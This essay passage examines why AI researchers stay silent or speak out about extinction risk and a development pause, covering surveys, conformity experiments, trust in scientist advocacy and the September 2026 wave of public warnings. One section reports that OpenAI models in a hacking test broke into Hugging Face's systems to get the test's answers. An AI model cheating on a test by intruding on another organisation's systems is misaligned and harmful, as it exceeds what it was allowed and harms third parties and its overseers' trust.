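Real thresholds are messier, because a researcher cares who has spoken as well as how many, often sees only part of the group, and may become bolder or more timid for reasons unrelated to colleagues. But experiments support the idea that an early dissenter matters a great deal. When Solomon Asch had groups of actors give obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines, many volunteers went along with them, but a single ally who answered correctly cut the pressure to about a quarter of what it had been. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that leading researchers backed an Anthropic colleague in warnings in September 2026. This may have been a cascade of this sort, though it can look the same when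 people react separately to the same news.

In this model, the effect of Petra's silence depends on her threshold. If it rose from 1 to 2, her caution keeps eight other people quiet. If it rose from 8 to 9, her caution keeps at most one other colleague quiet. She can't tell which case she is in, because nobody publishes their thresholds. She isn't to blame for other people's timidity in the way she would be for her own lie, but she can't assume that her silence affects only what people know about her.

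### Why private agreement is not enough

Sometimes people need to know more than that others agree with them. Suppose two senior researchers at rival labs, Ines and Tom, would each call on both companies to stop, but only if the other did so on the same day. A friend tells each of them in confidence that the other is willing. But Ines doesn't know whether Tom has heard about her, and if he hasn't, he will stay silent and leave her to speak out alone. The friend could assure her that he has heard, but then Tom, if he is equally careful, may wonder whether she has received that assurance.

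If the three of them talk in one room, the problem disappears. Each sees the other hear everything, so their willingness becomes common knowledge, not just something each has been told. The political scientist Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), explained public ceremonies partly by the fact that people who attend one learn what everyone else has just learned. Most people don't reason through endless steps about what others know, but common knowledge still affects their behaviour. In experiments published in 2014, Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues gave people a choice between a safe option and a more profitable one that paid only if a partner chose it too. Participants chose the joint option much more often when a loudspeaker had announced the opportunity to both partners than when each had heard of it privately.

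Petra can tell the committee what she thinks without common knowledge, but she would need it, or something close to it, for acts that are worth doing only if others join in. An enforced pause is such an act for both companies and governments. That is why the Center for AI Safety wanted well-known names under its 2023 statement. A survey can show everyone that a third of researchers want AI to develop more slowly, but no researcher learns from it who else would say so at a hearing.

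### What AI researchers say when they are not named

Surveys offer a way to check what people have inferred from silence. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake.

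The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10%, double the figure from the 2023 survey. The mean was 18.3%. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers put it at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. When asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%.

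Given these answers, Petra's committee would be wrong to infer from experts' silence that hardly any researchers take extinction seriously. It would probably be right to infer that most don't want to halt AI development, since only a third favoured even a slower pace. The answers don't support campaigners who say that a silent majority favours a pause.

Opinion may have moved since 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 39.2% thought frontier development should slow down, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% would keep the current pace. The headline gives the share wanting a slowdown as almost 40%. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) seems to describe the same poll, but adds the first two groups together and reports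 that more than half favour slowing or stopping. Both are accurate, but readers who saw only one would get a different impression of expert opinion depending on which they saw. A poll of 103 people is too small to establish whether most researchers favour slowing or stopping.

With a 10% response rate, the larger survey could also be far off. If researchers who want a slower pace were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 20%, not 34%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 51%. Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That is reassuring about visible characteristics, but nobody can check the opinions of people who didn't answer. Wording matters too, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that seemingly unimportant differences in framing changed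 answers in earlier rounds. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who answered the 2023 survey, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism.

AI researchers appear much less alarmed when the question is worded differently. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had published AI papers. They invited 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024, had a response rate of 7.6%, and analysed 4,260 answers. Asked what worried them most about AI, only about 3% of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use, other misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices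 dominate the debate and make researchers look more preoccupied with extreme outcomes than they are.

The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about fraud. But one might expect someone who gives extinction a one in ten chance to mention it first. Some researchers may hold their number loosely, having given one only because they were asked. Others have no number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, some put the risk at 60 to 80%, some called it low, and a third group answered that nobody knows enough to estimate it. If that third group says nothing in public, both alarmed and sceptical listeners can count its members as allies.

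Surveys are least informative about the people whose silence matters most to legislators. Portfolio notes that frontier-lab staff are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts sample, since their companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Their views may well differ from those of academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than lab staff that it would lead to explosive growth. The research group Palisade has published video interviews with twelve current and former lab employees, several of whom speak openly about extinction. These interviews provide very little evidence about the views of colleagues who declined. According to SMARTmania,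 Palisade acknowledges that it found participants through its own contacts, that mostly people with something to say agreed to talk, and that safety teams are over-represented.

### Does the public misjudge what experts think?

Researchers have measured this directly for climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* asked 10,527 people what share of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. On average, they guessed about 12 points below the true figure of 97%. Such errors can affect politics. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which support for environmental policies fell when people read that 80% of scientists agreed rather than 98%.

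Nothing comparable seems to exist for AI risk. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years. That gap is large, but it doesn't show what the public believes experts think. People may know that experts are more hopeful and disagree with them.

If the public misjudges how alarmed experts are, it isn't clear in which direction. Leahy and Alfour kept meeting people who thought that most safety experts saw an acceptable way to continue, which suggests the public underestimates experts' alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues suspect that the public overestimates it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers a little evidence for their view. It surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard and found that, before the event began, the median listener put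 the risk of extinction or disempowerment at about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. But people who choose to attend an event on extinction aren't typical, and they may fear it without having any view of what most experts believe.

The climate comparison also fails because climate scientists have a 97% consensus to report, whereas AI researchers are divided. An honest correction would have to report that half of them give catastrophe at least a 10% chance and that most don't ask for a slower pace. If the climate experiments carry over, hearing about this disagreement will reduce support for regulation. Simon's colleagues might therefore prefer him to keep his doubts to himself, so that the experts look more united. They would be asking him to help create a false impression of agreement, and anyone who objects to Petra's silence because it misinforms the public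 has to object to this too.

Correcting people's beliefs about others doesn't always change what they do. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* describes an experiment in which information about other people's support for climate action had no obvious effect on actual donations. The 27-country study found that learning the true consensus slightly raised belief and worry but didn't directly raise support for public action. But Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found a clear effect among 500 young married men in Saudi Arabia. About 87% privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of the others did. Telling them the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%.

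The difference may arise because a donation costs the same whatever the neighbours think, while the Saudi men held back partly because of what they thought other men would say. If so, correct information about experts' opinions may do little to motivate a voter who has no view on AI. It should have the most effect on people who already have a view and think they are alone in it, many of whom are experts.

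### What researchers learn from one another's silence

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers often misjudge their colleagues' views. The 327 respondents, about 5% of those eligible, were active researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. They said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

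Respondents were most wrong about how many of their colleagues believed that existing methods, with enough data and computing power, would solve practically any important problem in the field. They expected 47% to agree, but only 17% did. They also underestimated by 19 percentage points how many thought that most published work in the field was of dubious scientific value. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who are critical of the field's standards may be less likely to voice their criticism in public. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average.

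However, researchers guessed roughly correctly how many of their colleagues thought that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks should be a significant priority for the field. Some 58% did. This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers were all secretly worried and each thought they were alone, at least in 2022, before ChatGPT. It is weak because someone with no idea what colleagues think will guess about half, which was nearly right here. The survey also didn't include a question about a pause.

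People who work on AI safety misjudge each other as well. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most didn't think that safety research and work on more capable AI were incompatible, but they expected their colleagues to think so. Berg has since said that the sample broadly supported pausing AI or slowing it dramatically. A safety researcher who doubts the case for a pause may therefore be right to feel outnumbered, but may still overestimate how hostile colleagues would be to other dissenting views.

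These mistakes can shape what researchers study. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids an important topic because she thinks that the community doesn't value it and that reviewers will reject her papers. Suppose a doctoral student wants to work out how inspectors could verify a pause. She finds few earlier papers, and although several professors have told her privately that the question is important, she can't cite those conversations. Her supervisor also thinks it's important, but he advises a safer topic because he thinks hiring committees will disagree. She takes his advice, so the next student who searches the literature also finds few papers.

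Unfamiliarity makes this worse. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 77% of AI experts agreed that catastrophic risks deserve to be taken seriously, but 63% didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Experts who knew such concepts tended to see more risk, and the paper infers that scepticism may come largely from not having read the literature. The link could equally arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read it. In either case, a reviewer who doesn't know the basic idea is a poor judge of a paper that builds on it.

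People who hide their doubts may even punish others for voicing them. Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy (2009) had volunteers go along with a group's mistaken judgement, for example by praising an unintelligible academic text. Those who had conformed then rated a lone dissenter more harshly when the group could see their ratings than when it couldn't, apparently to prove that they had meant what they said. A professor who privately favours a pause could likewise judge a job candidate harshly for openly supporting one, and the other members of the committee would learn to keep quiet.

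The same effect can occur in Simon's organisation with the opposite opinion. A new employee who finds the case for extinction risk weak looks for an internal critique and finds none, because Simon and others like him never wrote down their doubts. He may conclude that he has missed something, or that doubters aren't welcome, and leave. Each departure makes the remaining staff more uniform and the next doubter more conspicuous. Donors may then take the staff's near-unanimous alarm as independent confirmation of the danger, even though much of that agreement exists because doubters left or kept quiet.

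## What has happened when experts spoke out?

Petra keeps quiet about a pause because she expects the committee to trust her less if she mentions one. Researchers have tested similar fears in experiments that describe invented cases of scientists taking public positions and ask people how much they trust them. In the summer of 2026, many employees of AI companies began saying publicly what they had been telling one another, which provides a real case to compare with the experiments.

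### Does taking a position cost a scientist trust?

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and wrote six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. They showed his biography and one of the posts to each of 1,235 Americans (the figure given in The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*). In the mildest post Wilson reported a recent finding. In others he described the risks of climate change, weighed up several policies, or called for action without saying what kind. One of the two boldest posts recommended limiting carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants, and the other recommended building more nuclear plants.

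The team published its results in 2017. Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos describes the drop as slight. But the test was a gentle one. As a member of the team points out in The Conversation, participants never saw the interview itself, and a single post is easy to ignore. The experiment could also have missed a small cost. If the team divided participants evenly, about 206 people read each post, and a comparison between two groups of that size has only about a one in three chance of detecting a drop of 0.15 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.)

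In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) found that activism lowered scientists' credibility in two experiments. In the first, 491 Americans each read statements by two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave talks and interviews as a self-described neutral expert. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, but they agreed with the two about equally. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist who only taught and did research with one whom police had arrested for trying to block trains. Trust in the activist's expertise was 0.63 standard deviations lower, and participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for the other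 scientist's. They also trusted the activist's whole field a little less.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) told 2,856 Americans about a scientist who either endorsed or joined a protest against oil and gas drilling. Joining did no more damage to the scientist's credibility than endorsing. However, as Thürmer and colleagues point out, no participant read about a scientist who stayed out of the matter altogether. The experiment therefore shows that experts who have already taken a side lose little more credibility by joining a protest, but it doesn't help Petra decide whether to take a side in the first place.

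Experts lose much more trust when they take sides in party politics. In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, gave half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half a message about the journal's new visual design. Reading about the endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed and impartial, by 0.85 and 0.63 standard deviations respectively. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37% of the Trump supporters in the control group asked for one from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Reading about it also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden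 supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

Individual scientists also lose credibility when they are openly partisan. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. Respondents found strongly Republican academics 39% less credible than neutral ones and strongly Democratic academics 11% less credible. For moderate Republicans and Democrats, the drops were 9% and 7%. A second sample of 2,000 people gave similar results.

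### Why the experiments disagree

One reason is the policy the scientist recommends. People objected when Wilson recommended more nuclear plants but not when Wilson recommended limits on coal plants, although both are specific measures against the same danger. So people seem to object less to advocacy itself than to advocacy of policies they dislike or find controversial.

Partisanship matters more. Participants in Kotcher's experiment rated all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, whereas an endorsement of Biden is plainly political. Zhang makes the same distinction, saying that Kotcher studied policy advocacy while he studied political advocacy.

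The two studies also differ in that Wilson was one man and *Nature* is an institution. Readers may expect a journal to stay out of politics, or may take its endorsement to represent the views of many scientists. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Alabrese and colleagues found large penalties for individuals. Researchers could measure how much being an institution adds with an experiment that attributes the same endorsement to a journal in one version and to a single researcher in another.

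None of these experiments tested an AI researcher who calls for a pause. Like the nuclear plants, a pause is a specific and disputed remedy, but it had not become identified with one party by September 2026, when both Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for investigations into AI. If that remains true, Petra's case is closer to Wilson's than to *Nature*'s, and she should expect to lose a little trust by telling the committee that she would prefer a pause. She would risk losing more by praising the party that supports one. Simon's loss would depend on his audience, because respondents in the study by Alabrese and colleagues tended to give lower ratings to academics whose politics they opposed. His doubts about extinction might greatly reduce his funders' trust in him without affecting a sceptical journalist's.

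Scientists may also expect more punishment for speaking out than they would receive. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty for political posts, and they overestimated what the experiment had found. Many also said they hesitated to share political views on social media. The overestimate fits Nate Soares's claim that experts exaggerate how much candour will hurt them, though he was talking about extinction and these scientists were predicting reactions to party politics.

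The closest experiment on AI compared messages rather than the people delivering them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of several themes on 1,063 respondents. Existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while harm to jobs and to children mobilised them most. This gives campaigners a reason to talk about something other than extinction, but it doesn't give Petra a reason to hide her view from a legislator who asks for it, because she can answer him without trying to mobilise anyone.

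Zhang's experiment also produced a more awkward result for people who stay silent to protect their credibility. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure there had been one. Zhang takes this as evidence that they were reacting to news about the journal, not just to being reminded of politics. If so, some of their earlier trust depended on not knowing about the endorsement. A committee's trust in Petra may likewise depend on not knowing what she wants. She can fairly reply that the members would be wrong to trust her less for it, but by staying silent she decides for them which facts about their witness they should take into account.

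### From the July break-in to the September essays

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. OpenAI (2026) says the test measured how well the models could hack, so staff had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the models were active on Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but that OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own.

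Experts disagreed about how worrying the incident was. OpenAI called it unprecedented and later "a warning shot". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thought the agent had cheated to do what its makers asked, and denied that it had gone rogue. Both descriptions fit the facts. A system that cheats its way through another company's defences can be dangerous without having rebelled, but the incident is weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power for its own sake.

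A week later, on 28 July, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, the request for tools that could slow automated AI research if necessary. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so junior employees of those companies who signed were agreeing with their leaders. According to Axios, Sam Altman said on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The signatories also wanted quite different things. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause", whereas Leo Gao used his comment to call for slowing the race. Readers have to look at the personal comments to learn what a particular signatory thinks, and only 76 of the 1,171 names have one.

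Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was much less ambiguous. He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". By the next day the post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him the same day with the estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

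Others followed within days. A New York Times report, republished by the Irish Times, drew on accounts from a dozen employees of AI companies and named two of them. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Staff also urged their executives to pause development until better safeguards were in place.

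Altman then told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to Business Today, he warned that AI agents might be able to take over parts of the internet within six months to a year. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, replied that "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. They asked for a slower pace, but Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

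### Had the experts been hiding anything?

Coxon accused his seniors of much the same thing that Leahy and Alfour had alleged in 2023. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but tell colleagues that they are afraid. His former colleagues' messages support him. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, adding that it was just public now. Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public and that this was good.

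These remarks are better evidence than anything Leahy and Alfour offered, because the employees were writing to one another and had no obvious reason to pose. But they come from a few people at one company, and "we all" in a group chat may mean only the people who like that chat. Coxon himself described OpenAI differently, saying that many of its staff had not fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation. If he is right, those staff were not withholding the view, because they didn't hold it.

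Much of what shocked people had also been public for years. Geoffrey Hinton and Musk had both given odds of up to 20%, and in 2025 Amodei had told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". So the surprise of millions of people in September doesn't prove that the experts had withheld their estimates. Some had given them in interviews that few people read or remembered. The public had heard much less about how common such fears were among staff, and how many staff members wanted to go slower.

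The silence did not end in September. Most of the dozen employees who were sources for the New York Times report remained anonymous, including those who described colleagues pressing for a pause. Several of the current and former lab employees in Palisade's video interviews spoke openly about extinction, but they were a small, self-selected group.

### A cascade, or a response to the same news?

The week after Coxon's resignation looks like a cascade, in which each person speaks because others already have. Connor Leahy, now at the campaign group ControlAI, called it "a bit of a dam break" after people had long feared seeming too extreme. But people may also have spoken because they had become more afraid. The difference matters a lot ethically, because if staff had wanted a slowdown for years but didn't want to speak alone, their silence had misinformed the public all that time. It would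 be unfair to accuse them of withholding their views in the spring if they only changed their minds in July.

They had plenty of reasons to change their minds, and Axios lists several from before the letter. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had learned to find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June it disclosed that its AI was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The break-in followed. Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave reasons like these. Matthew Rahtz of Google, for example, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, instead said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies and countries may need to coordinate.

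The dates don't establish whether Coxon's resignation prompted others to speak out. He resigned seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and then researchers at three companies and the heads of four spoke within about four days. The July incident alone can't explain that timing, but Coxon's influence could. However, OpenAI had released a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, only five days before he resigned, and some of the people who seemed to be following him may have been reacting to the model. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that its arrival fuelled a debate inside the company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

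Coxon's own account combines the two explanations. He told the New York Times that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had made him more concerned, but also that "it was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". The news may therefore have prompted Coxon to act, and his example may then have moved others who had been worried for longer.

The most useful evidence for separating these explanations would be dated records of private opinions, from anonymous staff surveys or old chat messages. If private alarm was already high in the spring and only public statements increased, people mainly became more willing to speak. If private alarm rose in July, people changed their minds because of the news. The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* could also say when they started collecting signatures, since the break-in can't have prompted anyone who signed before hearing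 of it.

Comparing workplaces would also help. Everybody in the field read about Hugging Face and could try the new models, but only some had a colleague who spoke out. If the news was responsible, public warnings should have increased at about the same time among university researchers, at labs with no early speaker, and on Coxon's old team. In a cascade, they would start near the first speakers and spread outwards. A researcher would have to leave out executives, who face different pressures, and allow for the fact that worried people choose worried colleagues.

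A full account would also include what happened to the sceptics. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia both disparaged Coxon's warnings, but as chief executives they didn't need their colleagues' permission to do so. Somebody like Simon, working on a safety team at Anthropic, might have found his doubts harder to voice in the middle of September than in June. If so, the events that freed alarmed employees to speak would also have silenced others, and the public's picture of expert opinion would still have been distorted, though in a different way.

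### What the speakers were accused of

Many people took Hubinger's post for advertising, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Axios reports that others thought he had blundered. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and his denial is somewhat more credible because he had given up his job. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is harder to judge because he warns about AI while raising money to build more of it. Still, telling investors that nobody knows how to control the product would be an odd way to sell it, and his call to slow down would hurt Anthropic's business if anyone acted on it. People who suspect him of marketing can reasonably wait to see whether he accepts limits on his own company.

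This suspicion comes partly from earlier silence. If lab staff had routinely said what they thought for years, a warning just before a share sale would have been nothing new.

Delangue instead questioned Coxon's competence. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air conditioning technician about climate change. The comparison has some force, since building models doesn't make anyone an expert on human extinction. But it does less to undermine Coxon's other claim, that people at the labs are privately afraid. He had worked at two of them and needed no such expertise to report what colleagues told him.

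Another complaint is that the warnings frightened people. Nathan Gardels argued in the magazine *Noema* that month that conceding the danger raises public anxiety. It probably does, but that counts against speaking only if people become more worried than the evidence warrants. The way experts talk can make people more worried than that. As Axios observes, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, but the public hears it as it would hear the same odds for a plane about to take off. An expert who gives the number without explaining where it came from will predictably mislead people, even if it is her honest estimate. She can avoid this by saying that it is a judgement, not a measurement, and that other well-informed people put the figure far lower. Hiding the estimate would spare people some anxiety only by giving them a false picture of what she thinks.

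Executives also faced a legal risk. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down, because competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they sell. A lawsuit soon followed. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that people who pay for chatbots claim the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement between rivals. The claim is an allegation, and several people can say the same thing in public without having agreed on anything. But the legal risk gives a chief executive a real reason to take legal advice before announcing what his company will do if its competitors do likewise. It is a much weaker reason for keeping quiet about how dangerous he thinks AI is, and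 it hardly applies to an employee like Steele or Kirsch, who can't commit a company to anything.

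## May others press experts to declare, and what can they do instead?

Jacob Coxon and the researchers who followed him in September 2026 decided for themselves to speak. In 2025, Bagiński and Buteau had asked the AI safety community to press such people to do so, by praising the heroism of those who join a frontier lab and speak out against the race, and by being "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who join and say nothing. If Petra took a job at a lab and kept quiet about wanting a pause, they would want her friends to wonder whether she was really there for the salary.

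Because speaking out has personal downsides, they regard it as evidence that someone didn't take their job just because it is interesting and well paid. But praise reduces those downsides. The more admiration and friendship a declaration brings, the more reason careerists have to make one too, and the weaker it becomes as evidence of anyone's motives.

### Is it a threat to withhold esteem?

One commenter on their post wrote of trying not to give in to threats or "norm enforcement". One of the two writers replied that they had never intended to force people to support something they didn't believe, and that this part of the post was advice to onlookers. The commenter answered that a threat by proxy is still a threat, and asked how anyone enforces a norm without threatening those who break it.

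The writer replied that if somebody at a conference takes all the pizza while others are queuing, nobody threatens them, but they get dirty looks and perhaps a bad reputation. The writer conceded that "norm execution" would have been a better phrase, and said the main aim was for respect and friendship to go to people who deserve them, not to change what anyone does. The commenter still thought this would be a threat to anyone who cared about the writer's respect.

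In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that refusing a threat leaves people worse off than they would be in the normal course of events, while accepting an offer leaves them better off. By this standard, promising to praise staff who speak out is an offer. Deep scepticism about staff who stay silent looks more like a threat, because it would deny them the good faith that colleagues normally presume. The pizza is a poor comparison because everyone in the queue saw who took it, but nobody can see why a researcher is silent.

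Threats aren't always wrong. A woman may tell her brother that she will stop lending him money unless he gives up gambling, because the money is hers. Likewise, nobody owes lab staff admiration, but people owe each other a fair reading of their motives, and silence is weak evidence of greed. Bagiński and Buteau had in mind only staff who would prefer a ban, but onlookers can't tell who those are, so they would also suspect staff who disagree or haven't made up their minds.

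The post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* describes another harm of presuming bad faith. When groups expect to be enemies, they stop looking for arrangements that would suit both, and conflict becomes more likely. Its main example is hostility between AI company leaders and the US government, but a lab researcher who hears that campaigners presume she is corrupt also has little reason to keep talking to them. Some commenters objected that people may need to know who is acting against them, and that anyone who softens their words to avoid enmity is no longer simply saying what they think. Another commenter sensibly suggested criticising what people do without telling them what kind of person they are. For example, a critic can say that Petra's silence misinforms the public without guessing that she stays for the money.

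### How pressure spoils the evidence

A participant in the thread about lab staff didn't want peer pressure to push anyone into statements more extreme than their real views, but thought that was a distant prospect. Someone replied that it was distant only because no norm yet required such statements. They expected the pressure to become common once a norm existed, and pointed to what had happened with statements about social justice.

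The result would be the preference falsification that Kuran described. In the invented figures used earlier, a single call for a pause multiplied the odds that most experts favour one by five, raising an observer's belief from 50% to 83%. Suppose that under pressure an expert calls for a pause with probability 0.60 if most experts favour one and 0.50 if few do. The observer now hears far more declarations, but each multiplies the odds by only 1.2, raising that belief from 50% to about 55%.

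Pressure could also work as Bagiński and Buteau hope. If it mainly led reluctant believers to declare, the probabilities might become 0.60 and 0.10, and declarations would be common and informative. But a norm that rewards declaring one conclusion also rewards people who declare it without believing it.

Pressure towards other conclusions does the same damage. Simon could earn his colleagues' trust by professing a fear he doesn't feel, and an alarmed engineer could protect her promotion by laughing at talk of extinction in front of a manager who finds it silly. A norm that rewarded people for saying what they think, whatever their view, would distort the debate less. But Simon's colleagues would then have to praise him for saying the danger is far-fetched, which would be hard for them because they believe such statements could get everyone killed.

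### Nagel, the ballot and people without a view

The philosopher Thomas Nagel has defended reticence in public life. In a passage that *Nagel on Cultural Liberalism* (2006) reproduces, he calls "the demand that everyone stand up and be counted" one of the most effective invasions of privacy, and treats anticommunist loyalty oaths for teachers as an extreme form of the same demand. He thinks even a true orthodoxy becomes suffocating when people have to affirm it to show that they are on the right side. He would rather leave disagreements unspoken, without requiring anyone to lie.

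This is a good argument against loyalty tests within the AI safety community, but a weaker one against a legislator's question. Gardner explains in *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, a review of Nagel's book, that Nagel mainly warns against public confrontation over attitudes to personal life. Nagel still thinks the important battles include those over how to arrange institutions and use public resources, and a pause would involve both. He does extend reticence to some political opinions, since he wants even fascists to be able to keep their views to themselves. But he objects to forcing a choice on people merely because they speak the language. The committee has a better reason to ask Petra, because it invited her for her judgement.

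The reticence Nagel describes also depends on both people knowing what they are leaving unsaid. He imagines two writers who meet at a party after one has published a harsh review of the other's book. They talk stiffly about real estate, but neither deceives the other, because both know about the review. The committee, by contrast, doesn't know what Petra is leaving out.

Democracies protect political reticence most firmly through the secret ballot. Before Britain introduced it in 1872, a landlord could find out how his tenants had voted and evict those who defied him. Under a secret ballot, a tenant can't prove how he voted even if he wants to, so nobody can reliably buy or punish his vote. *Land and Power* (2008), by Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson, presents evidence of such pressure in Chile. Right-wing parties did much better in places where many farmworkers depended on landowners,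 but that difference disappeared after Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958.

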